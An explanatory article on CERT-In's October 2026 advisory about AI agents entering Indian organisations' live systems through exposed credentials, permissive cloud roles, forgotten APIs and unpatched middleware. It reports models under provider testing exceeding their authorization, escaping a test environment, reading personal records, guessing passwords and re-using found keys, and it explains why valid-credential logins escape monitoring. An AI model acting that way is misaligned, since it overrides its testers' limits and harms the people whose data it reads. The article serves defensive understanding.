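# Exposed credentials and other weaknesses exploited by AI agents in CERT-In's October 2026 advisory

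## What did CERT-In report in October 2026?

The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) is the government agency that handles cyber incidents in India. On 15 October 2026, it warned that AI agents (software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out work with little human direction) had accessed Indian organisations' computer systems without permission. Some of these agents belonged to AI companies that had been testing them, and criminals ran the others for money. CERT-In traced both kinds of intrusion to ordinary security failings, starting with passwords and keys that organisations had left where outsiders could find them.

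An AI agent works towards a goal by choosing a step, issuing a command or calling another program as a tool, checking the result and choosing the next step. It can go on like this for hours or days, whereas a simple chatbot stops after answering a question. The agents in CERT-In's account entered live systems, meaning systems in real use with real data, such as a bank's customer database rather than a test copy filled with invented customers. A credential is anything that proves to a system that its holder may enter, such as a password or the keys and tokens (long strings of characters) that programs use to log in to one another.

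### The agency and the advisory

CERT-In sits under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology and takes its mandate from section 70B of the Information Technology Act, 2000. According to PIB's *CERT-In* (2026), a factsheet from the government's Press Information Bureau, the agency works to prevent cyberattacks, monitors threats in real time and coordinates the response to incidents. In 2025 it handled more than 2.9 million incidents and, by PIB's count, issued 1,530 alerts, 390 vulnerability notes and 65 advisories. An advisory is guidance, like the agency's white papers and guidelines, and it describes a threat and recommends how to respond.

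CERT-In's October 2026 advisory, *AI Agents as Attack Vectors* (CIAD-2026-0049), is listed under *Advisories* on the agency's website. Its subtitle names its two subjects, "Unauthorized Access by Agents under Evaluation" and "Misuse of Open-Source Agentic AI Tools". CERT-In rated its severity Critical.

If the numbers run in order through the year, this was CERT-In's forty-ninth advisory of 2026, which is about the pace of 2025. Issuing one was therefore not unusual, but a Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026), called its contents India's first official account of this kind. CERT-In first describes two categories of incident, then observes that the agents worked fast and used conventional weaknesses, and then turns to remedies.

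CERT-In's October advisory reported events that had already happened, whereas its earlier advisory on the general subject, CIAD-2026-0020 of 26 April 2026, warned of a risk. CyberPeace's *Frontier AI and Cyber Risk* lists the April advisory under the title *Defending Against Frontier AI Driven Cyber Risks*. According to Zee Business's *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026), the agency warned in April that the most capable AI models could now find software flaws, write code to exploit them and run attacks in several stages. OECD's *India's CERT-In Issues High-Severity Warning on AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), an AI-generated summary, noted no specific incidents.

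### The test incidents

The first category comes from "multiple voluntary disclosures" that CERT-In said it had recently received from AI model providers, the companies that build and run the models. While the providers were carrying out research and evaluation on the internet, their models had accessed the live systems of Indian organisations using credentials and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed. The models read business records, including personal data and confidential material. None of the organisations noticed, and the providers found every incident through internal reviews.

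CERT-In said the models' actions "exceeded the authorization of their assigned tasks". An evaluation measures how a model performs on a task, and the task limits what the model may access. By the providers' own account, the agents did something the testers had not allowed. The affected organisations had not agreed to anything either.

CERT-In's phrase "research and evaluation" does not specify what the agents had been asked to do. It could cover an agent that was told to practise breaking into a dummy network and wandered into a real one, or an agent that was asked to look up a business, found a key and tried it. These are rather different failures, because only the first agent was supposed to be attacking something. Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026) has the agents straying out of AI companies' "safety tests", which is narrower than CERT-In's phrase, since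 CERT-In did not say what the tests were for. CERT-In placed the research and evaluation "on the internet", which suggests that at least some of the agents had a connection to the outside world from the start, and it did not describe agents escaping from a sealed laboratory.

The providers reviewed their own tests and told CERT-In what they had found, and CERT-In published a summary. This seems fairly strong evidence that the access happened, since a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing incident, and CERT-In's reference to "recorded activity" suggests that somebody had logs. It is much weaker evidence of how often such incidents happen, because a review finds only what the reviewers look for, and a provider that never looked would have had nothing to disclose.

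### The criminal campaign

The second category covers deliberate attacks. CERT-In found these cases through its own threat hunting, which means searching for signs of intruders before anyone has raised an alarm. It described a financially motivated campaign against Indian entities in which the attackers used "AI-native offensive-security frameworks". An offensive-security framework is a toolkit for attacking computer systems. Security professionals use such toolkits legitimately when companies hire them to attack their systems, with permission, and report the weaknesses. "AI-native" means that the toolkit is built around AI models, so that agents do much of the work. The frameworks CERT-In described are open source, so anyone can download the code, alter it and pass it on under another name.

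CERT-In wrote that the frameworks "continue to be misused and rebranded" and that it had seen a large number of deployments on infrastructure in multiple countries. This means many copies of the tools are running around the world, but it doesn't measure how many attacks India has suffered. CERT-In concluded only that ready-made intrusion software is widely available. A report from the news agency PTI, published in The New Indian Express as *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026), likewise described deployments on servers in several countries.

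CERT-In also says that incidents came to light through its forensic analysis of suspicious activity, but does not say which ones. They were probably those involving criminals. If the providers disclosed every test incident, forensic work cannot have uncovered those first, though it may have added details afterwards.

The criminals' agents did what their operators wanted, but the agents under test did not. AI companies can tighten their tests, which should reduce the test incidents but does nothing about a criminal who runs open-source software on rented servers. In the criminal campaign, CERT-In wrote of a "final impact" within hours of the first entry. For the test incidents, it recorded data being read but no damage to the systems. An exposed key works equally well for both kinds of agent.

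### What CERT-In did not publish

CERT-In did not name the AI providers behind the test incidents, the models, or the organisations, and it did not say what sector the organisations were in. It referred to "multiple" disclosures without saying how many. Since one disclosure might cover several organisations, even an exact number would not show how many systems the agents entered. CERT-In gave no dates beyond the word "recently", so an outsider cannot tell whether the agents ran on the newest models or on ones that the providers had already replaced.

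The agents read personal and confidential records. CERT-In did not say whether the contents are still in a provider's logs, whether anyone has deleted them, or whether anyone has told the people whose details were in them. For those people, this is probably the most important gap in what CERT-In reported.

CERT-In gave just as little detail about the criminal campaign. It did not name a victim, an attacker or a tool, or give a figure for the losses.

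Leaving out names is easy to defend. Naming an organisation that has not yet changed its exposed keys invites further attacks, and a provider that expects to be named in the press may be less willing to disclose an incident voluntarily. Neither point explains why CERT-In could not give the number of cases or a range of dates.

Two weeks after the advisory, Pereira (2026) wrote in *Black October Gets Worse*, a piece for the Indian site Sify, that the agents and models were still unidentified. No later report seems to name a provider, a model or an affected organisation in the Indian cases.

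The Reuters report in The Straits Times did not connect OpenAI or Anthropic to the Indian cases, but it described incidents that both companies had disclosed elsewhere as background. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its models had breached a start-up during testing, and it later apologised after its agent hacked an Australian government website. Anthropic had disclosed at least four instances in 2026 of its models hacking external systems. These incidents are of roughly the same type as the Indian cases, which makes both companies plausible but unconfirmed sources of the agents involved.

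### Where press accounts depart from the text

The Reuters and PTI reports follow CERT-In's advisory closely. Some other accounts depart from it, and their mistakes are worth correcting because those accounts are easier to find and read than the advisory.

CERT-In reported that "none" of the companies knew that anyone had breached their networks. Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) changed this to "most", as did the summary line of *Why India's Cyber Agency Is Worried About AI Agents* (Aryan, 2026), published on the news site Rediff on 24 October. The difference matters because "most" implies that a few companies noticed the intrusion and that others could learn from what they did right, but CERT-In reported no such companies.

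"Most" doesn't seem right even if one also counts the criminals' victims. CERT-In's "none" refers to the test incidents, but it also wrote in its opening paragraph, which covers both categories, that the affected organisations could not detect the access on their own.

Business Standard also wrote that the AI models and agents "targeted" companies. That word fits the criminal campaign. For the test incidents, CERT-In used the word "reached" and did not claim that any agent under test had singled out an Indian company.

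Pereira's article also used the word "exfiltration", which means moving data out of a system to somewhere the intruder controls. Pereira wrote that the agents' actions had resulted in it, whereas CERT-In wrote only that the agents read records. The two overlap somewhat, because an agent that reads a file over the internet receives its contents, and some of them may well end up in its operator's logs. But "exfiltration" normally suggests that somebody set out to take the data and keep it, and CERT-In did not report that about the test incidents.

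The same article describes the agents executing commands and using tools inside the Indian systems. That seems to come from CERT-In's general definition of an AI agent, which lists those abilities, and not from its account of what these agents did. Pereira also mentions reported losses of ₹300 crore (3 billion rupees) at smaller Indian lenders over two months. CERT-In's description of the campaign doesn't include that figure or link the campaign to those lenders.

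A month after the advisory, Goswamy (2026), in *What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India's Cyberspace*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, described the matter as India's "first cyber incident carried out by an AI agent rather than a human". It may only be the first that India has disclosed, since earlier incidents could have gone unnoticed. There was also more than one incident, because CERT-In had several disclosures from AI providers, plus a criminal campaign in which humans were clearly involved.

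## How do exposed credentials let an outsider into a live system?

Most login checks test only the credential, so an outsider with a working password can log in as the employee or program it belongs to without having to break in. This works only if the outsider can find the credential and reach the system over the internet, and the system still accepts the credential.

### Where the credentials were

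In its account of the test incidents, CERT-In listed application settings, public code repositories and overly permissive cloud service roles as places where credentials were exposed. It also identified the root weaknesses behind all the recent incidents, including the criminal campaign. The PTI report in The New Indian Express lists exposed credentials and keys first among these weaknesses, and says they were in places including source code, public repository histories and configuration files.

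A code repository stores a program's source code together with its earlier versions, so some of the credentials found in repository "histories" may no longer have been in the current code. A cloud service role is a different kind of weakness from the others because it is a set of permissions, not a place where a password is stored. CERT-In did not say how many credentials came from each place.

Credentials end up in code and settings because programs have to log in to other programs. For example, an online shop's website looks up orders in a database that requires a password. The website has to log in at any hour without someone typing the password, so the password has to be stored where the website can read it.

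The quickest place to put a password is the source code. A developer who wants to check that a connection works types the password into the program, which programmers call hard-coding, and then leaves it there. Anyone who can read the code can read the password, so the password becomes public when the code does, for instance when a company releases an internal tool as open source or a contractor keeps a copy of the work in a public repository. Code also reaches outsiders when it runs on their devices. Part of a website runs in the visitor's browser and a phone app runs on the user's phone, so every user receives a copy of any key stored in that code.

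Configuration files partly solve this problem by keeping settings that differ between installations, such as the database's address, account name and password, separate from the code. Developers can then share the code without the settings, as long as they don't upload the configuration file too. They often keep it in the same folder as the code and instruct the repository software to ignore it. If somebody forgets the instruction, or renames the file so that the instruction no longer covers it, the next upload can include the password. A badly configured web server can also send the file to visitors like an ordinary web page.

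Credentials can also be exposed in the instruction files that AI coding agents read at the start of every session. These files are supposed to hold a project's conventions and background, but *The New .env*, research by the security company Radware, found live keys in them too. (A ".env" file is a common type of configuration file for keys.) One note that Radware saw repeatedly explains how to fix an "API key invalid" error, which a program reports when another service rejects its key. The note identifies the problem as a placeholder, a dummy phrase where the key should go, and presumably gave the real key as the solution. Many credentials probably get into files this way, when someone writes down a fix that worked. It is unknown whether any of the credentials in the Indian incidents came from an instruction file.

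### Why the system accepts a stranger

In a typical password login, a person or program sends an account name and a password. The system runs the password through a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string and is impractical to reverse. It then compares the result with the string it stored when the password was set. If the two match, the system opens a session with the account's permissions, regardless of who sent the password. Many of the keys and tokens that programs use also work regardless of who sends them. Programmers call one common kind a "bearer token" because anyone who bears it can use it.

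Organisations can require employees to enter a code from a phone as well as a password, which stops somebody who has only the password. This is harder to arrange for a program, which has to log in unattended. An organisation can also set its database to accept connections only from its own network, so that a leaked password is useless to an outsider who can't get onto that network. Any extra checks the organisations in the test incidents had did not stop the agents from reading the records.

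A valid login also attracts little attention. Much security monitoring is designed to detect signs of forced entry, such as repeated wrong passwords, or known malicious software, so a correct password on the first attempt looks like normal use. Rajesh Chhabra, who manages the security company Acronis's business in India and Asia, told Business Standard that such access makes an intrusion "invisible to any security measures".

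An outsider who logs in with a valid credential can still be detected. The login normally appears in the organisation's logs, if it keeps them. Monitoring software can also flag an account that has always connected from one server in Mumbai and suddenly connects from abroad, or one that reads a thousand times as many records as usual. Ganesh Iyer of the security company Trellix advised businesses to ask for concrete evidence that an AI-powered defence can identify the misuse of a valid credential, which suggests that some products can.

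Both executives sell security products, but their narrower claim that a valid credential gets past many alarms is consistent with CERT-In's finding that none of the organisations in the test incidents noticed the access. The finding doesn't prove the claim, because some of the organisations may not have had adequate monitoring.

One credential can also lead to others, because the files an intruder reads may contain more of them. *AI Agents Have Accessed Indian Firms’ Systems & Sensitive Data Without Permission*, an article by Kanchwala in the Free Press Journal, gives more detail on the breach that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and accessed the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face confirmed unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several service credentials, and replaced the affected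 credentials. If it had only closed the original way in, anyone who had copied those credentials might still have been able to use them.

### A password deleted the next day

An invented example shows why deleting a credential doesn't undo its exposure. Meera works for a furniture shop and is writing a program that emails customers when their sofa is on its way. The program reads names and addresses from the shop's customer database, which accepts connections from the internet. Her code is in a public repository because developers at the delivery firm use it too.

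On Monday, Meera types the database password into the code to test the connection, then commits the code to the repository. A commit is a saved version of the project. On Tuesday she notices the password, deletes the line and commits again, so the current file no longer contains the password.

If a developer commits a password to a code repository on Monday and deletes it later, the password remains in Monday's commit. Git, the software behind most code repositories, keeps earlier commits so that developers can see who changed what and undo changes that break something. A person who copies the repository normally gets this history, including the password, along with the current files.

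Editing a file in the repository doesn't change which passwords the database accepts, because the database is a separate system. On Friday a colleague finally sets a new password at the database and cancels the old one.

| Day | What happens | Is the password in the current file? | Is it in the history? | Does it open the database? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Meera commits the password | Yes | Yes | Yes |
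| Tuesday | Meera deletes the line and commits again | No | Yes | Yes |
| Friday | A colleague cancels the password | No | Yes | No |

From Tuesday to Friday the project looks clean and the customer database is still open to anyone who has the old version.

Meera could instead have tried to remove the password from the history, which Git allows but makes awkward. Git calculates each commit's identifier from its contents and the identifier of the commit before it, so changing Monday's commit also changes the identifiers of all the commits that follow from it. Everyone who works on the project then has to move to the rewritten version. Rewriting the history also doesn't change copies that people have already made. The delivery firm has one, and so might anyone else who came across the repository on Monday.

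Cancelling the password stops every copy from opening the database, including the ones Meera doesn't know about. The old password can then stay in the history, although it remains a problem if she used it somewhere else.

The exposure can also come much later than the mistake. If the shop had kept the repository private at first and made it public two years later, Monday's commit would normally have become public too. By then Meera might have left the company, and her colleagues would have had no particular reason to look for a password that was in the code for only one day.

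### The same credential in separate operations

CERT-In reported that agents in the test incidents were "re-deriving and re-using the same exposed credential in separate operations". It did not explain "re-deriving". The term most likely means that an agent began a new task without the credential, searched again and found the same one. It could also mean that agents reassembled the credential from pieces, such as an account name in one file and a password in another.

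On either reading, the credential still worked when an agent came back to it, so nobody had cancelled it. This is unsurprising, since none of the affected organisations had detected the access. If an agent did find the credential again from scratch, the place where it was exposed was also still open.

Anybody might have been able to find the exposed key, but the fact that two operations found it is weaker evidence of this than it seems. If both used the same model, the second agent may have followed the same route as the first, and a different searcher might have missed the key. CERT-In didn't say whether the operations shared a model or even a provider. It also didn't say how far apart they were. This matters because an organisation has little chance to react within an hour, but a key still in place six months after the first intrusion shows a problem with the organisation's own checks.

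Reuse also makes failures harder to count. Two operations that used the same credential could appear as two incidents, even though they come from a single mistake. Cancelling the credential after the first operation would have prevented the second from using it.

CERT-In (2026) made a more general version of this point in May, in its Blueprint for defending against AI-assisted exploitation. The Blueprint argues that as attackers need less time to exploit a weakness, how long weak credentials and other openings "remain discoverable and exploitable" becomes a critical risk factor. For Meera's password, that time runs from Monday's commit until her colleague cancels the password on Friday. Her deletion on Tuesday doesn't shorten it for anyone who looks at the history.

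### How common exposed credentials are

Exposed credentials are common enough that an agent with internet access could plausibly come across one. *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub* (Arghire, 2026), an article in the trade publication SecurityWeek, reported that public repositories on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, contained more than 500,000 active credentials. Active credentials still work, so the figure excludes the many passwords in public code that no longer open anything.

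About 200,000 of the 500,000 credentials became public after GitHub turned on push protection by default. Push protection checks code as a developer uploads it and blocks the upload if it contains anything that looks like a credential. The summary of Arghire's article describes this share as "nearly half", but it is about 40%.

GitHub began turning on push protection by default for public repositories in early 2024. The figure can't show how well this blocking works, because it excludes the credentials that were stopped. It is also biased towards recent leaks, because owners have had more time to cancel old credentials and some of those have expired. Newer credentials would therefore make up a large share of those still active even if developers were leaking fewer each year.

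The figure shows that default blocking leaves a sizeable gap, partly because of how the blocking works. Push protection is best at recognising keys with a fixed format, such as those that a large cloud provider issues with the same opening letters each time, and a password that Meera made up has no such format. Developers can also override a block, perhaps because they believe the key is only for testing. Because push protection checks new uploads, it misses credentials that are already in the history.

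The 500,000 figure could understate or overstate the danger. Researchers can count only the credentials they recognise, and they can't properly test a stranger's database password, so a count of active credentials probably misses many passwords like Meera's. But some active credentials open only an empty test account. The great majority of GitHub's hundreds of millions of repositories contain no active credential, but that offers little protection because software can search a large number of them quickly.

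*28,000 Exposed Git Repositories Leak Credentials* (Abdullahi, 2026), published by eSecurity Planet in August, reports that researchers found 28,000 exposed repositories containing active credentials for services including Amazon's cloud platform AWS, the payments company Stripe, OpenAI and GitHub. The consequences depend on the service and the credential's permissions. For instance, a cloud key may give access to stored files or databases, while a GitHub credential may give access to private code, which can contain more credentials.

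This figure counts repositories, and one repository can contain several credentials, so it isn't comparable with the 500,000. The two figures also can't be added together, because they may overlap. They may describe somewhat different mistakes, too. The owner of a public GitHub repository has usually chosen to make it public but overlooked the password inside. An "exposed" repository might be one the owner never meant to publish, such as a project folder that somebody copied onto a web server along with its version history.

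Neither figure is specific to India or gives India's share. Some of these credentials very likely belonged to Indian organisations, since India has one of the largest populations of GitHub users in the world. No published source links the credentials in CERT-In's incidents to those in either count.

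## What other weaknesses did the advisory name?

According to The Hacker News' *CERT-In Warns AI Agents Accessed Sensitive Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026), CERT-In's list of "conventional" weaknesses includes, besides exposed credentials, overly broad cloud permissions, forgotten interfaces between programs, payment keys stored in readable form, control panels open to the internet, and poorly maintained middleware (software that links an application to the systems behind it). CERT-In also named exposed connection settings in its account of the test incidents.

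### Permissive cloud service roles

An organisation that rents storage and databases from a cloud provider specifies who may use them by assigning roles to employees and programs. The provider accepts or refuses each request according to the permissions in the requester's role. A permissive role allows more than the employee or program needs.

The rule against this, called least privilege, is that each person or program gets only the access its task needs. Suppose the furniture shop where Meera works has a program that shrinks photos for the website. The program needs to read and replace files in one folder. Under least privilege, its role allows only that, so it can't open the customer database or delete invoices.

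The rule is widely accepted but tedious to follow. Large cloud providers offer thousands of separate permissions, and a developer often can't tell in advance which ones a program will need. The program stops with an "access denied" message, the developer adds a permission, and the program stops again at the next step. Granting access to everything solves the problem in a minute. The developer may intend to narrow the role later, but nothing prompts them to, because excess permissions don't cause the errors and complaints that missing ones do.

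Permissions also tend to accumulate, because an employee who moves from accounts to marketing gets new ones and often keeps the old ones. Sunil Sharma of the security company Sophos told Business Standard that organisations should apply least privilege to AI agents as well, and treat each agent as a distinct identity. An account shared by several agents needs every permission that any of them needs.

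CERT-In also listed roles in "backend-as-a-service" products. The Hacker News reported that some of these roles gave ordinary users, and even people who hadn't logged in, broad power to read and write data. A backend is the part of an app that runs on servers, and these products let a company rent one with a database, file storage and a login system. The app on a customer's phone often connects directly to the rented database, so the database's access rules may be all that stops one customer from reading another's records. Developers often start with open rules to get an app working, and the app works just as well if they never tighten them.

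An outsider can exploit a role like that without a leaked password. Broad read access exposes the records, and broad write access also lets the outsider change or delete them.

It isn't entirely clear what the cloud roles did in the test incidents. CERT-In listed them with the configuration files and code repositories where the credentials and settings were exposed. Read literally, the list means the agents found credentials through the roles, which could happen if a role let strangers open a storage folder with a key in it. The Hacker News treats the roles as a separate way in. On both readings, somebody had granted access that outsiders should not have had.

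### Exposed connection settings

Connection settings are the details a program needs to reach another system, typically the system's address, the database name and the account name. Developers often write them as a single line of text, which may include the password. CERT-In did not describe the settings, but it named them separately from credentials, so some may not have contained a password.

Database settings without a password usually don't give an outsider access, but they show where to try a password found elsewhere, such as in old code. The settings alone are enough to get in if the database has no password, perhaps because its owners assumed that only computers in the office could reach it.

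CERT-In listed the same places for the settings as for the credentials, so the same mistakes probably leaked both. People are also less careful with settings. A developer who would never publish a password may leave the database's address in public code because it looks harmless. That view is reasonable if the database is otherwise well protected, since an address is hard to keep secret for long, but not if the organisation relies on the address staying secret.

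### Old, unused and test APIs

CERT-In listed old, unused and test application programming interfaces (APIs) that were still reachable from the internet. An API is a set of requests that one program accepts from another. For example, a delivery firm's software might use a furniture shop's API to look up the delivery address for a sofa.

Old APIs stay online because switching one off can break systems that still use it. When the shop brings out a new version of its API, the delivery firm may need months to change its software, so the shop keeps both versions running. By the time the delivery firm has moved, the developer who knew about the old version may have left, and nobody else wants to switch it off in case the warehouse still uses it.

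Test APIs can be forgotten in a similar way. A developer puts one online for a demonstration, perhaps with the login checks turned off and a copy of real customer data behind it, and then moves on to other work. The organisation may later improve its security without updating either kind of forgotten API. An old version that still connects to the live database can expose current records because its security checks may be five years out of date.

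### Payment keys in plain text

CERT-In listed as a weakness payment API keys stored in plain text, where anyone who opens the file or database entry can read them. A payment company uses these keys to identify the businesses that use its API, such as a lender sending out loans or a shop taking payments and issuing refunds.

Storing a key in plain text on a private server matters mainly once an outsider has got onto the server some other way. The organisation can't hash the key as it would a customer's password, because its software has to send the real key to the payment company. It can encrypt the key, but the software then needs a second key to decrypt it, and that key has to be stored somewhere too. Specialised storage services handle this fairly well by releasing a key only to approved programs and recording each request, but they take work to set up and the organisation can process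 payments without one.

The harm can be immediate, because the key may let its holder move money. On 9 October 2026, six days before the advisory on AI agents, CERT-In warned of attacks on digital lenders, payment providers and other financial firms. The Hacker News reported that the attackers stole API credentials and used them to call the firms' fund-transfer and loan-payment APIs directly. They sent the money to mule accounts, which are bank accounts that criminals use to receive and pass on stolen money. Calling an API directly may also bypass checks in the lender's own application, such as a manager's approval for a large loan.

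CERT-In's warning, updated in early November, listed cryptocurrency exchanges among the targets, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In: AI Cyber Gang Targets Banks, Fintech Firms* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers* (2026) reported that the money quickly left the mule accounts through withdrawals or transfers over IMPS and NEFT, two Indian bank-transfer systems. IMPS transfers normally arrive within seconds at any hour, so a lender has little time to stop them.

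### Management interfaces and middleware

CERT-In listed management interfaces that were exposed to the internet. Administrators use these interfaces, which may be web pages, to control a system, for example by creating accounts, changing settings or restarting a server. An organization may expose one so that remote employees and contractors can use it, since this is quicker than setting up a private connection. Some products also make the interface reachable by default. Most require a login, so an outsider still needs a password or a software flaw to get in. An outsider who gets in has an administrator's powers, which may include turning off the logs.

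CERT-In listed unpatched application middleware, where organisations had not installed the maker's fixes for known flaws. Such middleware might pass orders from an online shop to its warehouse, or manage the shop's connections to its database. Some of the unpatched middleware also had weak credentials or lacked multi-factor authentication (a second check on top of the password, such as a phone code).

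Middleware is easy to neglect because customers never see it and several applications may depend on it. Restarting it to install a fix risks breaking other teams' work, and leaving it unpatched usually causes no trouble. Weak passwords can also stay in place because replacing one means updating every application that uses it.

An unpatched flaw can let an outsider in without a credential, and middleware often stores the passwords for the systems it connects. CERT-In's May Blueprint set a 12-hour target, where applicable, for fixing flaws that attackers are known to exploit in internet-facing and critical systems (The Hacker News, 2026). A company that installs fixes once a month could miss that target by weeks.

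### How the weaknesses combine

The damage from a leaked key depends largely on the role attached to it. Suppose the furniture shop keeps its photos, invoices and database backups with the same cloud provider, and the key for its photo program leaks.

| What the key's role allows | What an outsider can read | What an outsider can change |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing one photo folder | Sofa photos, most of them already on the website | The photos |
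| Reading every stored file | Photos, invoices and the nightly backup of the customer database | Nothing |
| Reading and writing every stored file | Photos, invoices and the nightly backup of the customer database | All of these, including the backup |

With the narrow role, the shop may have to spend an afternoon replacing photos. Either of the broad roles exposes every customer record, even though nobody has touched the customer database. If the stored files also include the shop's payment key in plain text, the outsider may be able to issue refunds. The developer who gave the photo program a broad role probably wasn't thinking about payments, which the program doesn't handle.

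Least privilege can't always reduce the damage this much. Meera's program emails customers about their deliveries, so it needs their names and addresses, and anyone who gets its password can read them too. The shop could limit the program to customers who are waiting for a delivery, but it couldn't remove all access without giving up the emails.

Some combinations of weaknesses don't involve a leaked credential. A forgotten test API with no login check does little harm if it can read only invented data, but the same API with a broad role on the live database exposes real customers' data. An outsider could also get onto a server through a flaw in unpatched middleware and find a payment key there. In the Blueprint, CERT-In warned that a vulnerability in one component, cloud service or exposed interface may have a "cascading impact across interconnected environments".

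CERT-In did not publish the full sequence of steps for any of the Indian intrusions. It named credentials, settings and roles together in its account of the test incidents, so an agent may have used several of them in one intrusion, or different agents may have used different ones.

### Which incidents involved which weaknesses

| Weakness | Where CERT-In named it |
|---|---|
| Permissive cloud service roles | Account of the test incidents, and the list for all incidents |
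| Exposed connection settings | Account of the test incidents |
| Old, unused and test APIs | List for all incidents |
| Payment keys in plain text | List for all incidents |
| Exposed management interfaces | List for all incidents |
| Unpatched or poorly protected middleware | List for all incidents |

CERT-In introduced the list as the root weaknesses "across all" the recent incidents driven by AI agents. It did not break the list down by category or tie any weakness specifically to the criminal campaign. The Hacker News says the weaknesses lay behind both kinds of incident, which is fair for the list as a whole, but every item did not necessarily play a part in both.

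The payment keys seem to fit the criminals better, because criminals who want money could use them, while the agents under test only read business records, as far as CERT-In reported. Unpatched middleware also seems to fit the criminals better, because CERT-In wrote that they used their tools for "exploitation", which often means taking advantage of software flaws, and did not mention such flaws in its account of the test incidents. The old APIs and management interfaces could belong to either category.

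The 9 October warning doesn't settle the question of the payment keys, because it may concern different attackers. At that point CERT-In went no further about AI than saying the attackers may have used AI-assisted tools, and The Hacker News noted that the agency had not said whether those attacks were part of the campaign in the 15 October advisory. By November, Hindustan Times was reporting that hackers had used AI agents against payment platforms, which makes a connection more plausible. The connection is still unconfirmed, and two unrelated gangs using the same open-source tools could look much the same.

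## What difference did it make that the intruder was an AI agent?

A person who found one of the exposed keys could have used it just as the agents did, so the organisations in the test incidents would probably have missed a human intruder too. The agents do seem to have sped up the criminal campaign, though CERT-In published little to show by how much.

### Why nobody noticed

Suppose Meera's delivery program logs in to the furniture shop's database every morning and reads the names and addresses of about 40 customers. A person or an AI agent using the program's password would look like the program at login, so any sign of trouble would be in details such as when the login happens and which records are read.

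| Record | What Meera's program normally leaves | What a stranger with its password might leave |
|---|---|---|
| Database login log | One login each morning from the shop's server | A login at 3 a.m. or from an unfamiliar address |
| Database query log | Requests for about 40 customers | Requests for thousands of customers, or for data the program never uses |
| Network traffic log | Small transfers to the shop's server | A large transfer to an outside address |

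An agent may be harder to spot here than a person. Meera's program sends requests quickly and evenly, and an agent might too, whereas a person typing by hand pauses and makes mistakes. An alarm that looks for human behaviour on a program's account could catch the person and miss the agent. But an agent that read every customer record in a minute would still stand out.

Somebody also has to keep these records and look at them. Logging every read takes up storage and can slow a busy database, so a small organisation may not do it. Logs also expire, and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an annual study of breaches by a Google-owned security company, describes 90 days as the standard period for keeping them. If an AI provider told a company in September about an intrusion in May, and the company followed that standard, its logs from May would already be gone. CERT-In gave no dates, so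 it's unclear whether the Indian organisations still had their logs when they learned of the access.

Detection probably depends more on how an intruder gets in than on whether it is an AI agent. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies*, reported that the model accessed these systems during a cybersecurity test and that in one case it guessed passwords repeatedly. A company is more likely to notice repeated guesses than a login with an exposed key.

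Guessing seems to have been the less common way in. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. In most cases they got in by basic means, including exposed credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), an article on the cybersecurity news site The Record. Google and Meta are therefore also possible but unconfirmed sources of the Indian disclosures.

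### How often organisations miss a breach

Many organisations learn of a breach from somebody else. In the attacks Mandiant investigated in 2025, the organisation found the first evidence itself in 52% of cases, up from 43% the year before. An outside body told it in 34% of cases, and the attackers did in 14%. In ransomware cases, where the attackers eventually have to announce themselves to demand payment, they were the ones who told the organisation 44% of the time.

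In Mandiant's cases, 48% of the organisations did not find the breach first. If each organisation in the test incidents had the same 48% chance of missing an agent, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would miss it is 23% for two organisations, 11% for three and 2.5% for five. CERT-In did not publish how many organisations the providers disclosed access to. If it was two or three, it would not be very surprising that none of them noticed. If it was ten, something about these intrusions or these organisations was probably unusual.

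The comparison is rough, and it probably makes the Indian organisations look worse than they were. Mandiant investigates targeted attacks that somebody eventually discovered. Many of those did visible harm, such as locking files or putting stolen data up for sale, which gives the victim a reason to investigate. The agents under test only read records, and a curious human who did the same would have given the organisations just as little to notice.

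Mandiant found that some human intruders already stay hidden in a network for more than a year, often by using legitimate credentials and the network's own tools, with little custom malicious software. The median time to discover an intrusion was 14 days across all its 2025 investigations, but 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who had got into companies.

In one respect, discovery was more likely because the intruders were AI agents, since the providers reviewed their own tests. A human intruder doesn't usually have an employer who reviews the intrusion and contacts the victim, and criminals who run their own agents won't do so either.

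### Speed and parallel agents

CERT-In's evidence about speed came from the criminal campaign, where it said agent tools had cut the time between first access and "final impact" from days to a few hours. It did not define "final impact", but in a campaign for money the term presumably means the point at which the attackers had taken money or data or locked the victim's systems.

A difference of this size could decide whether anyone has time to respond. Suppose an attacker gets into a lender's systems at 11 p.m. on Saturday. If the attack takes three days, staff who arrive on Monday morning have until late on Tuesday to stop it. If it takes four hours, it is over by 3 a.m. on Sunday, and staff who read the alarm on Monday can only use it to help explain what happened. Sunil Sharma of Sophos told Business Standard that organisations should test their response for "a 2 am scenario". Sophos sells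 monitoring and incident response, so he has an interest in saying this, but this example supports his advice.

It is harder to tell how much of the change is due to AI. CERT-In did not say where its figure of "days" came from. It may have compared the campaign with earlier attacks in India, or with its analysts' general experience.

Criminals were also getting faster for other reasons. In some attacks, one group breaks in and a second group does the damage. Mandiant found that the median time between the first group's entry and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It attributed the drop to closer cooperation, since the first group now often installs the second group's preferred software during the break-in. Mandiant did not consider breaches in 2025 to be "the direct result of AI". Its figure covers only one step of an attack, so it isn't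 comparable with CERT-In's.

Agents still seem a likely explanation for the Indian campaign. An intruder in an unfamiliar network has to work out what is there and what to try next, which involves a lot of reading. An agent can read a long file in seconds and keep working overnight.

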